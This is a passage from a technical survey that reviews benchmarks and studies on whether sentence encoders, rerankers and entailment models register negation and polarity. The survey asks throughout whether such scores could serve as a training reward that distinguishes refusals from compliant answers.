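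One control experiment bears on whether polarity blindness comes from topical training. One version of the model was trained with wrong candidates picked at random, which a model can usually reject by topic, and another on triplets that included real contradictions. On TruthfulQA, which neither version had seen, the gap between correct and incorrect scores was 3.9 points with random wrong candidates and 23.4 with contradictions. On image captions with irrelevant alternatives, the random version did better, by 42.5 to 23.3. These results suggest that a model learns to separate the kinds of text its training contrasts. The two versions also used different datasets, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it is more direct evidence than a comparison of finished encoders.

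MATCHA, as the paper describes it, passes each token through the network separately and then averages the results, so word order cannot affect the vector. "The drawer is locked, not broken" and "The drawer is broken, not locked" contain the same words and would get the same vector. Training can make the metric sensitive to the presence of "not", but the vector doesn't record what "not" applies to.

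The study also tested 23 embedding models, including several built on large language models. MATCHA had the widest gap between correct and incorrect candidates on SNLI, MultiNLI and TruthfulQA, while most of the 23 gave both high scores. Similarity scores from Mistral-7B embeddings exceeded 0.9 whether or not the texts agreed. Many encoders, including MPNet, did well when the correct candidate had to score only slightly higher than the incorrect one, but failed as the required gap grew. This pattern is expected when scores are mostly in the right order but close together.

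Li and colleagues regard gaps below 0.1 as too small to be meaningful. This standard makes sense for choosing one cutoff for many datasets, but a training reward can use smaller gaps if the better response gets the higher score.

### A negated sentence against a paraphrase

Whether the similarity gaps have the right sign depends on which sentence the reversed one is compared with. Cao tested this for eight encoders, using sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark. A rule-based tool added or removed a negation in the first sentence of each pair, for example changing "The horse is white" to "The horse is not white". Cao checked whether each encoder placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to its partner in the benchmark.

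| Human similarity rating of the partner, from 0 to 1 | Share of cases in which the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.6% |
| 0.8 to 1 | about 23% |

The first row is the most striking but the least worrying, because partners rated below 0.2 are often about something else, while a negated sentence keeps the topic. Most people would probably also call "The horse is not white" closer to "The horse is white" than a sentence about the weather is. Only the last row clearly counts errors, because there the partner means almost the same as the original.

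Encoders score a true paraphrase below a negation in roughly one case in four. The polar-bear headline, which eight of nine encoders got wrong, was much harder than usual. Across the rows, the negation outscores the partner less often as the partner gets closer in meaning, which also fits the two-part model of the cosine. In every band and for every encoder, the similarity between a sentence and its negation was between 0.6 and 1.

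On the near-equivalent pairs, the best and worst of the eight encoders were only 11 points apart. The best, mxbai-embed-large-v1, chose the paraphrase 83.6% of the time, and the worst, e5-base-v2, 72.6%. Two older encoders scored 71.5% and 73.8%. Some of these errors may have little to do with negation, because the negated sentence also keeps nearly all of the original's wording. Frias raises this objection to such comparisons in general. The reworded refusal shares hardly any words with the reference refusal, so encoders would probably do worse on it than on a typical near-equivalent pair from the benchmark.

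A sentence can also reverse another's meaning without a word like "not" and still get a high similarity score. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used MPNet to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. An encoder that learned only to lower the score whenever "no" or "not" appeared would do even worse on this example, because only the sentence that agrees contains a negation.

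Cao ran a harder test that rules out this shortcut. In the SemAntoNeg benchmark, an encoder has to pick the true paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates that combine negations with opposites. For example, "The drawer is not closed" would be a paraphrase of "The drawer is open". The eight encoders averaged 58.6%, and the two older ones averaged 33.3%, the same as random guessing.

Three encoders built on large language models had mixed results on the same benchmark. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct reached 81.8%, the best score of all. SFR-Embedding-2_R and gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct scored 58.5% and 55.0%, about the same as the much smaller encoders. SFR-Embedding-2_R is also built on a 7-billion-parameter model, so using a large language model evidently doesn't guarantee that an encoder handles negation well.

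### An anchor in another language

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of "not" without giving the negated sentence an advantage in wording, by putting the anchor text in another language. Its program takes an English sentence such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", converts it into a graph of its meaning, changes one element and generates a new sentence, here "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder passes if it places a translation of the original, for instance into Romansh, closer to the original than to the altered version. Wording gives little help either way because the two English sentences look almost equally unlike the translation.

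The researchers ran 14 encoders on three collections of translated texts covering more than 275 languages. Besides negation, they tested swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general one. They discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged, and a manual check of 200 pairs from each collection found at least 99% valid.

Negation was the easiest of the four edits to detect in all three collections. No encoder was perfect, but they evidently detected an added negation more reliably than a swapped subject and object. Sentence embeddings therefore probably contain some information about polarity, since without it the encoders could only guess which English sentence matched the translation.

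Accuracy was lower on longer texts, as the averaging formula predicts. Averaged over the four edits, it dropped by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs in one collection and by 16.0% in another, although each edit changed only one sentence. The negated sentence about Fulbright grants in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* may be an example of this difficulty. Larger encoders that use the decoder architecture of large language models did no better than smaller ones.

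The length result is a particular problem for a similarity reward when a model gives a long, cautious reply that matches the reference refusal almost throughout but grants the request in one sentence. The ALEE edits are closer to this case than to an ordinary compliant answer, which differs from a refusal nearly everywhere.

### Search queries with negation

NevIR, a search benchmark that Weller and colleagues introduced in 2023, also tests models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document. A model gets credit for the pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

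On NevIR, a model that ranks documents at random gets both queries right 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong and scores 0. A score near 0 therefore indicates polarity blindness rather than random guessing.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models. Their scores matched the published ones closely. The table shows a selection, on 1,380 test pairs.

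| How the model reads the query and documents | Model | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| One vector per text | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1% |
| One vector per text | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.0% |
| One vector per text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| One vector per text | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| One vector per token | ColBERTv2 | 12.8% |
| One vector per token | ColBERTv1 | 19.8% |
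| Query and document together | MonoT5-small | 27.7% |
| Query and document together | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Query and document together | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 65.2% |
| Query and both documents in one prompt | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Query and both documents in one prompt | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The ColBERT models closely resemble BERTScore because they match each query token to its most similar token in the document, as BERTScore does to compute recall. Both ColBERT versions fell below 25%.

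Every sentence encoder except GritLM-7B also did worse than chance, including others built on 7-billion-parameter models. GritLM-7B uses the same underlying model, Mistral-7B, as an encoder that scored 19.7%, so the difference presumably comes from training. GritLM was trained to generate text as well as embed it, which van den Elsen and colleagues suggest may have helped.

Models that process the query and the document together did better, and were often much smaller. MonoT5-small, with 61 million parameters, beat every encoder except GritLM-7B. Such a model can check whether a "not" in one text has a counterpart in the other, whereas an encoder fixes how much weight each "not" gets before the texts are compared. However, one model of this type, trained on the STS Benchmark's similarity ratings, scored only 24.9%.

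Search engines use separate embeddings, despite their drawbacks, for speed. A training reward compares each answer with a single reference, so there is less reason to use separate embeddings, although a larger scorer still adds computation to every training step.

*NSFL* (2026) reports results that show how encoders go wrong on NevIR. The encoder BGE-Large-v1.5 got both queries right for 25.6% of pairs and was right on 61.1% of individual queries. From these two figures one can work out the rest. Let B be the share of pairs with both queries right and S the share with exactly one right. Accuracy on individual queries is then B + S/2, so

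S = 2 × (0.611 − 0.256) = 0.71

That leaves about 3% of pairs with both queries wrong. The same calculation for a second encoder, E5-base-v2, uses its 19.1% and 57.7%.

| Encoder | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large-v1.5 | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| E5-base-v2 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

When an encoder got one query in a pair right and the other wrong, it had ranked the same document first for both. This happened in more than 70% of pairs, so some fixed feature of the documents usually outweighed the negation. But when the ranking changed with the query, it changed in the right direction almost nine times out of ten for BGE-Large and more than eight times out of ten for E5. An encoder with no information about polarity would have been right only about half the time. The embeddings therefore seem to contain information about polarity, but too weakly for it to decide most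 comparisons.

It isn't clear that newer encoders avoid the problem. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran NevIR queries against a whole collection of passages. Their baseline combined three search methods, with 70% of the weight on an encoder from the Qwen3-Embedding series. It got both queries right for 10.8% of 1,363 pairs. A BGE model that reads query and passage together reached 43.4% when it re-sorted the top 20 results, and the language model Qwen3-14B reached 59.0%. The baseline score doesn't measure the encoder alone, because the other two methods also affected the results, and the setting differs too much from the original to compare these scores directly with earlier ones.

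Even Qwen3-14B often failed to separate the two passages. It graded each one from 0 to 4 for how well it satisfied the query, and for about 27% of the queries it gave both the same grade, usually the highest. The baseline's ranking broke these ties, which accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. A language model that grades on a coarse scale can therefore, like an embedding model, fail to separate a text from its near-opposite.

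The benchmark may explain a few of the failures. NevIR's designers put human performance at 100%, but when Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of its queries, the reviewers called 19 ties and left four unresolved. In the 52 cases where they preferred one passage and the search had found both, they agreed with the official answer 47 times. This small sample suggests that no model should be expected to reach 100%, but it can't explain scores of 10 or 20%.

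Results also depend on the kind of negation. The search benchmark ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Truong and colleagues found that MPNet, which scored 8.1% on NevIR, was right on 69.3% of ExcluIR queries, where guessing gives 50%. van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on one benchmark and tested them on the other. Only MonoT5-base, which reads both texts together, improved on the benchmark it hadn't trained on. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) propose sorting such datasets by the types of negation they cover, which could help explain why training on one doesn't generalize to another. If skill at one kind of negation doesn't carry over to another, a good score on either benchmark is weak evidence that an encoder can tell a refusal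 from compliance.

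## Tests that separate wording from meaning

A test that compares a negated sentence with a restatement varies both the meaning and the amount of rewording. If the negated sentence scores higher, the scorer may be insensitive to "not", or it may lower the score for "not" but lower it more for the new words in the restatement.

Jaccard overlap measures this difference in rewording. It is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In the instructions that Frias studied, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. The filing-cabinet answers show the same pattern. Overlap with the reference refusal is 0.60 for the apologetic compliance, 0.48 for the look-alike compliance and 0.08 for the reworded refusal.

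A fair test needs four versions of each original text, or anchor. With the reference refusal as the anchor, they could be:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "I'm sorry, but I can't describe how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key." | "No, that request is one I must decline. Please call a locksmith." |
| Opposite meaning | "Sure, I can explain how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key." | "Push down the bar behind the top drawer, then pull." |

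The two texts in each column overlap with the anchor about equally, so comparing their scores shows how the scorer responds to meaning. Comparing scores within a row shows how it responds to wording.

A plain minimal-pair test compares the bottom-left text with the top-right one, so it makes scorers look worse at judging meaning than they are. Ordinary data can make them look better than they are. In the MATCHA tests, for example, a scorer could get the average order right just by matching words.

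### An audit with matched wording

Frias built texts with all four cells for two tasks. One was to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other was to decide whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had 10 anchors with four variants each, for 80 pairs in all.

Matching the overlap was hard. In a first, handwritten set, two groups of texts that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520. Frias then had a language model generate the variants and matched their overlap anchor by anchor. No encoder ran during this step, so the choice of texts could not favour any particular encoder.

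The results below cover nine configurations of seven encoders, each tested on two tasks, for 18 cases in total. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair from the group that should score higher does score higher than a randomly chosen pair from the other group. Random guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the pair that should score higher always scores lower.

| Group that should score higher | Group that should score lower | AUROC |
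|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, few shared words | Opposite meaning, many shared words | 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Same meaning | Opposite meaning, equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Many shared words | Few shared words, equal meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

Every row uses the same encoders and texts. When word overlap was equal, most of the encoders ranked meaning better than chance, although much less reliably than they detected shared words. A researcher who ran only the first comparison would conclude instead that the encoders rank meaning backwards.

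Frias also measured how far each edit moved the embedding. When the edits were not matched for word overlap, a reversal moved it less than a restatement in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated this as a main finding, then withdrew it because the restatements had replaced far more words. At equal overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

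Each of the 180 results covers one of 20 anchors in one of nine configurations, whereas each of the 36 is an average over ten anchors. An average can hide individual anchors where the reversal moved the embedding less. The 36 averages also reuse the same anchors and some closely related encoders, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent results would.

Encoders differed widely in how well they separated reversals from paraphrases. At an overlap of about 0.72, Frias found AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.790 on the two tasks for a BGE encoder, and 0.895 and 0.820 for mxbai. The deployed software check uses a shortened version of an encoder called nomic, which was at chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440 over all pairs at equal overlap. The samples are small, so even the 0.900 has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly above chance.

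The evidence against fixed cutoffs is stronger. The best cutoffs for texts with many and with few shared words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26), and a single cutoff cannot account for this difference. Frias tried five cutoffs found in existing software or vendor advice, from 0.30 to 0.95, on every configuration and task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on same-meaning pairs and on opposite-meaning pairs, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

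The deployed check, which had accepted the study-drug reversal, accepted all 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning and all 15 faithful ones. The 56 all scored at least 0.832, far above the cutoff of 0.60. Moving the cutoff would barely have helped, because no value gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it using the test data.

This check handled weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", worse than negations. On its two sets of rewrites, AUROC was 0.000 and 0.125 for weakened obligations, compared with 0.433 and 0.442 for negations. These comparisons don't control for text overlap, so the low values partly reflect how little such edits change the text. Still, softening a refusal from "I can't" to "I'd rather not" might reduce similarity very little.

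Frias tried to fix the check by using word overlap as well as cosine similarity. Balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of rewrites but 0.533 on a second set, written separately. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433 on the second set, and an entailment model also fell to near chance there. The rule fitted to one author's rewrites failed on another's because the relation between wording and meaning had changed. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

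Frias concludes that a cosine cutoff measures wording, and that developers should not rely on it alone to check whether two texts agree. A training reward has no cutoff, but it would still carry little information about meaning, because the average scores of same-meaning and opposite-meaning pairs differed by only 0.0009 to 0.087, depending on the configuration. The texts were short instructions in one style, labeled by a single annotator, so these values may not hold for refusals.

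### Hard triplets from real opinions

A hard triplet deliberately puts wording and meaning in conflict. It contains an anchor, a restatement of the anchor in different words and a reversal in similar words. Comparing the restatement with the reversal shows how an encoder handles that conflict, but it is a poor test of whether the encoder registers meaning.

Blair and colleagues made 875 hard triplets from opinions that people had written in surveys and on online deliberation platforms. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion twice, once to reverse its meaning and once to restate it in different words. One original begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The reversal changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", while the restatement argues for secular legislation. The encoder sentence-T5-XL scored the reversal's similarity to the original at 0.87 and the restatement's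 at 0.82.

For comparison, the researchers used natural triplets, which combine a participant's own text with one statement the participant rated higher and one rated lower. The table shows how often each encoder placed the right text closer to the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets | Hard triplets after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
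| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

BGE-large chose the reversal in about 94% of hard triplets, so its errors were systematic. Blair and colleagues infer that the encoders succeeded on natural data almost entirely because wording happened to correlate with stance. That is plausible, but the hard triplets don't establish it, because an encoder with a real but weak response to stance would also choose the reversal nearly every time if the wording always favoured it more strongly. The BGE encoder in Frias's audit did respond to reversals when the wording was matched, although those texts were instructions, not opinions.

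The retraining was brief. For sentence-T5-XL it took 750 synthetic triplets, 46 update steps and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. With anchor a, restatement p and reversal n, the loss was

L = log(1 + exp(−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n))))

which falls as the restatement gains on the reversal. To explain why this helps, Blair and colleagues write the difference between the two similarities as

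M = M_stance + λ M_wording

where ordinary cosine has λ = 1. In hard triplets, the wording term favours the reversal. They prove that if it does so on average, whatever the stance parts of the three texts, then every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. Training on such triplets should therefore reduce the influence of wording. The researchers stopped early because further training would push λ below zero, and the encoder would then penalize shared wording.

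After retraining, two of the four encoders, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base, still chose the reversal in more than two thirds of hard triplets. On natural data, the four encoders gained only 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points.

Another experiment varied the training triplets for sentence-T5-XL across all four cells. Training on the usual hard triplets gave 79.9% accuracy on the hard test. Accuracy was 78.9% when the restatement was also worded similarly to the anchor, so most of the benefit came from reversals in similar words. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 71.1% even when the restatement had similar wording and the reversal had different wording, though accuracy on natural data fell slightly. The model could have solved these 750 triplets by matching words, so the size of the gain suggests that it already encoded some information about stance.

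Blair and colleagues found more direct evidence that the information was already in the vectors. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and, for each of 11 datasets, fitted a separate linear map from its embedding to 20 numbers, using only participants' ratings and votes and no hard triplets. Comparing texts by distance in the new space gave 81.1% accuracy on the hard triplets, and in the example about religion the similarity became −0.74 for the reversal and 0.99 for the restatement. A linear map can only recombine what the embedding contains, so the original vectors must have distinguished the stances, even though their cosine ranked them no better than chance.

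Newer and larger encoders still confuse shared wording with shared meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, a 12-billion-parameter model. Both were nearly perfect when the misleading text named a different entity, but they struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or the relation between two things. The researchers also tested BERTScore on summaries. In 64% of cases, a text that copied the wording but was not a summary scored at least as high as the true summary. None of these tests isolates negation.

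### Why closeness is the wrong measure for finding contradictions

Some search systems look for contradictions, such as statements in a database that conflict with a new claim. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *SparseCL* that cosine similarity can't do this because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is close to C. Contradiction doesn't work this way. "The shop is open" and "The shop is not closed" both contradict "The shop is closed", but not each other.

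If two statements each have a cosine of 0.95 with a third, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.805 (2 × 0.95² − 1). In a single set of three texts, a statement's contradiction can still score higher than its paraphrase, but the limit is tighter with more texts. For two large groups of embeddings, the average cosine between the groups can't exceed the mean of the average cosines within them. An encoder therefore can't generally give contradictory statements higher cosines than statements that agree.

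This is an obstacle to finding contradictions, but not to rewarding refusals. A similarity reward should give high scores to answers that agree with the reference, and two texts that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an encoder that places refusals together and compliant answers somewhere else.

Xu and colleagues add a second measure to the cosine. They train another encoder so that two contradictory texts differ strongly in a few coordinates and hardly at all in the others. For embeddings h₁ and h₂ with d coordinates, they measure this by

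H = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length. H is 1 if the whole difference lies in one coordinate, and 0 if it is spread evenly. The final score is the cosine plus a multiple of H.

Before this training, H didn't distinguish contradictions from other pairs. For BGE, its median was 0.211 for contradictions, 0.211 for paraphrases and 0.212 for random pairs. An ordinary encoder therefore doesn't store contradiction in a few separate coordinates, as the three-number embedding in the introduction did with polarity. It may still encode polarity along a direction that combines many coordinates, which a linear map can find. After training, the median rose to 0.632 for contradictions, compared with 0.281 for paraphrases.

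Xu and colleagues tested the method on passages that GPT-4 had rewritten into paraphrases and contradictions. They measured NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passages rank nearer the top of the first ten results. Adding H raised BGE's score from 0.600 to 0.909 on one collection and from 0.595 to 0.967 on another. Training the cosine itself to bring contradictions together made two of three encoders worse on both collections and improved the third on only one, as one would expect if closeness is transitive.

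Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, take a different approach. Their encoder describes each text by several slots. Slot c has a commitment a_c between 0 and 1, for how firmly the text fills the slot, and a value v_c, which is a short list of numbers. Two texts q and d clash by

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ_c a_c(q) a_c(d) ‖v_c(q) − v_c(d)‖²

where n is the number of slots. The clash is large when both texts fill a slot with different values. It avoids the problem with closeness because two paraphrases can have the same value and both be far from the value of a contradiction. The final score adds a multiple of K to the cosine, and on Xu and colleagues' tests it did about as well as SparseCL.

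### Detecting contradictions without the query

Banerjee and Usbeck then found that these tests barely required comparing two texts. They replaced each query's learned representation with the average over all queries, so only the cosine still depended on the query. MOLDCAST kept 79% to 95% of its improvement over cosine. SparseCL kept 79% on a collection of debate arguments, and 28% and 63% on the two collections that GPT-4 rewrote.

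The contradictions were recognizable on their own because GPT-4 had often filled them with denials, placeholder names and deflating claims. In a pilot version of MOLDCAST, one slot had become a scale of polarity, from plain affirmative statements to sentences such as "It is not a Grade I listed building".

The same shortcut might partly explain why retraining worked in Blair and colleagues' experiments, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and test triplets. One of their checks makes this less likely: when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training rewrites instead, accuracy on GPT-4o's triplets was about the same, at 80.3%. The linear maps avoid the problem more clearly, because the researchers fitted them without rewritten texts.

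A detector could recognize a refusal without comparing it with the reference refusal, because whether an answer declines a request depends mainly on the answer and the request. But a detector that had learned only to count negations could mistake a compliant answer with many warnings ("do not force the drawer") for a refusal.

To rule out the shortcut, Banerjee and Usbeck built a new test from Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. Suppose sentence a says that a town had 1,200 residents and the revised sentence b says 1,400. A translation program paraphrases each sentence by translating it into German and back. The paraphrase of a should retrieve b, and the paraphrase of b should retrieve a. A score that didn't depend on the query would rank the same sentence first both times, so it would be right at most once.

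The target outscored the sentence that agrees with the query in the following share of 3,932 queries.

| Score | Contradiction ranked above the agreeing sentence |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.2% |
| SparseCL | 12.1% |
| MOLDCAST, 16 slots | 39.9% |

The 1.2% is low because the task was to rank the contradiction first, and cosine almost always gave it a lower score than the agreeing sentence. A similarity reward should rank the two sentences that way, so the result is not evidence of polarity blindness.

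Cosine could have chosen correctly by matching one word, without understanding the edits. The researchers kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalized word, so a paraphrase of *a* would contain "1,200", like *a*, while *b* would not. About 61% of the queries involved a changed number and 21% a changed name. Only 1%, or roughly 40 queries, involved an added or removed negation, so the overall result is almost no evidence about polarity. MOLDCAST itself had mostly learned to recognize numbers by their form, and the clash between 6 and 7 was as large as the clash between 6 and 90.

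### How vectors can register polarity while the ranking fails

Differences in word overlap explain the apparent conflict between these results. When a reversal shares far more words with the anchor than the restatement does, encoders often score the reversal as more similar, as they did in Frias's unmatched comparison and in the hard triplets. When both share about the same number of words, the better encoders usually score the restatement higher, but often by a small margin. The evidence therefore supports the general claim that reversals score close to the anchor, and the narrower claim that they often outscore restatements when they share far more of the anchor's words.

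In the two-part model of the cosine, either a reversal or a restatement can rank higher. A reversal always loses some similarity because its polarity changes, but a restatement ranks below it if the new wording lowers similarity by more, even though polarity has moved the vectors as it should.

The reworded refusal is therefore the difficult case for a reward, because it shares about as few words with the reference as the restatements that Frias's encoders ranked below reversals. A test on refusals would need all four kinds of answer to separate this case from easier ones.

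Blair and colleagues' linear maps are strong evidence that one encoder's embeddings contain information about political stance. Other aspects of meaning are harder to recover. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used sentence pairs from PAWS, a collection in which paired sentences share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning because of word order, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". When Deng matched paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs for word overlap, typical encoders had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.65 at telling them apart.

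A linear classifier on the embeddings hardly helped, raising one BGE encoder's score from 0.588 to 0.607. When language models with at least 1.5 billion parameters read both sentences together, a linear classifier on their internal vectors usually reached 0.90 or more. Deng could recover part of the information from the separate encodings with more flexible classifiers, which reached 0.68 to 0.87 but needed about 49,000 training pairs, roughly forty times as many.

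Reading both texts together was not enough either. A large BGE model that does this scored 0.940, while a similar Jina model, designed to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, scored 0.639.

Polarity is probably easier to extract than word order. Within one topic, each text is for or against something, so a single direction in the embedding can separate the two sides. No single direction could show, for every pair of sentences, whether both assign the same roles to the dog and the cat, because that is a relation between the sentences. Encoders in the ALEE results detected added negations more reliably than swapped roles, which fits this explanation. Granting or declining a request is also a property of a single answer, so a linear map might recover it, but neither Deng nor Blair and colleagues tested refusals.

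## Do entailment models handle negation better?

Natural language inference (NLI) models should handle polarity better than sentence encoders do, because they read both texts together and learn from pairs labelled as contradictions.

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for whether the premise entails the hypothesis (e), is neutral toward it (n), or contradicts it (c). The order of the texts matters. "Two poodles are asleep" entails "Two dogs are asleep", but the reverse pair is neutral, because the dogs could be terriers.

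### From three probabilities to one reward

A training reward has to be a single number. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) builds metrics for translations and summaries from existing NLI models, and tests five formulas for combining the label probabilities into one score. It applies each formula with the reference as premise and with the candidate as premise, and also averages the two results. The table shows what each formula gives when the model is certain of one label.

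| Formula | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −c | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| e − c | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| e − n | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| e − n − 2c | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The formulas differ mainly in what a neutral text earns. Under −c, an answer about the weather gets full marks because it contradicts nothing. Under e − n, a neutral text scores below a contradictory one. For translations, Chen and Eger found that plain e, averaged over both directions, was a good choice overall. As a reward for an answer y with reference answer y*, it would be

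r(y) = ½ [e(y* → y) + e(y → y*)]

where the text before the arrow is the premise. The reward is high only if each text entails the other. A refusal that adds useful advice would lose marks in one direction, since the reference doesn't entail the advice.

### Negation as a giveaway

The best-known failure of NLI models runs opposite to polarity blindness. A negation word pushes them towards "contradiction" even when the texts agree.

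The cause is how people wrote the training data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the correct label also depends on the premise. It got 67% of labels right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always picking the most common label gives about 35%. Words such as "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" were strong signs of the contradiction label, because writers asked for a false sentence often just negated something. For a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

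Negation explains only part of the classifier's success, because none of the words most strongly associated with contradiction appeared in more than 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses. Full NLI models did not depend entirely on such clues either. The best one Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 72.7% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, and 93.4% on the rest.

Later datasets show the same imbalance. In MultiNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), 48% of the pairs with a negation were contradictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples were entailment pairs with "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", and that standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs containing those words. The imbalance isn't inherent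 to the task, though. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations in the part written by lay people, but only one of the top three was a negation in the part written by experts.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined 100 errors by a strong model and attributed 13 to negation words that led it to wrongly predict "contradiction". They also added "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change any of the correct labels. The accuracy of six models fell by about 23 points on average.

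The extra errors were wrong "neutral" labels, with no increase in wrong "contradiction" labels, so this result doesn't add to the evidence of overreaction. In a second test, adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by about 17 points on average. Most of the extra errors therefore came from adding irrelevant words, which made the hypothesis look less like the premise.

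The same models also made errors that do resemble polarity blindness. When Naik and colleagues swapped one word for its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. In nearly nine in ten errors, the models chose "entailment", apparently because the sentences shared so many words. However, these models turned each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, so their errors may reflect the limits of sentence encoders more than those of entailment training.

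The giveaway matters most for a reward when the candidate is the hypothesis. The reworded refusal in the filing-cabinet example begins with "No", which could raise its contradiction score against a refusal it agrees with. Making the reference refusal the hypothesis avoids much of this problem, because its "can't" is then part of every comparison. Any bias from that word alone affects all candidates about equally and shouldn't change their ranking.

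Newer test sets focus on negations that determine the right label. NegNLI (Hossain et al., 2020) has 4,500 such pairs. NaN-NLI, from "Not another Negation Benchmark", uses sentences that are only partly negated, which makes it harder to tell what the "not" applies to. *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2022) sorts NLI pairs by kind of negation, including inability ("cannot") and prohibition ("do not"). That distinction would be useful in a test of refusals, since "I can't explain" declines a request, while "do not force the drawer" may be part of fulfilling one.

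### Language models as entailment judges

A developer can also skip specialised NLI models and ask a general language model whether one text follows from another. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reported early tests of this approach, in which the models generally scored below the baseline on NegNLI, NaN-NLI and a third dataset. Larger models were hardly better, even when the prompt included a warning that the task required reasoning about negation.

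More recent models do improve with size. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, took pairs from SNLI and FEVER, a collection of factual claims based on Wikipedia, and wrote a negated version of each hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that a film called "Quay" premiered in New York, and the two hypotheses are that it premiered in LA and that it did not premiere in LA. Exactly one follows, so a model that handled negation perfectly would be equally accurate on both versions. The researchers translated the English sets, of 2,600 and 6,261 items, into Czech, German and Ukrainian, and asked nine models for a true-or-false answer.

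| Model | Drop in accuracy with negation, FEVER | Drop in accuracy with negation, SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 8.8% | 11.0% |
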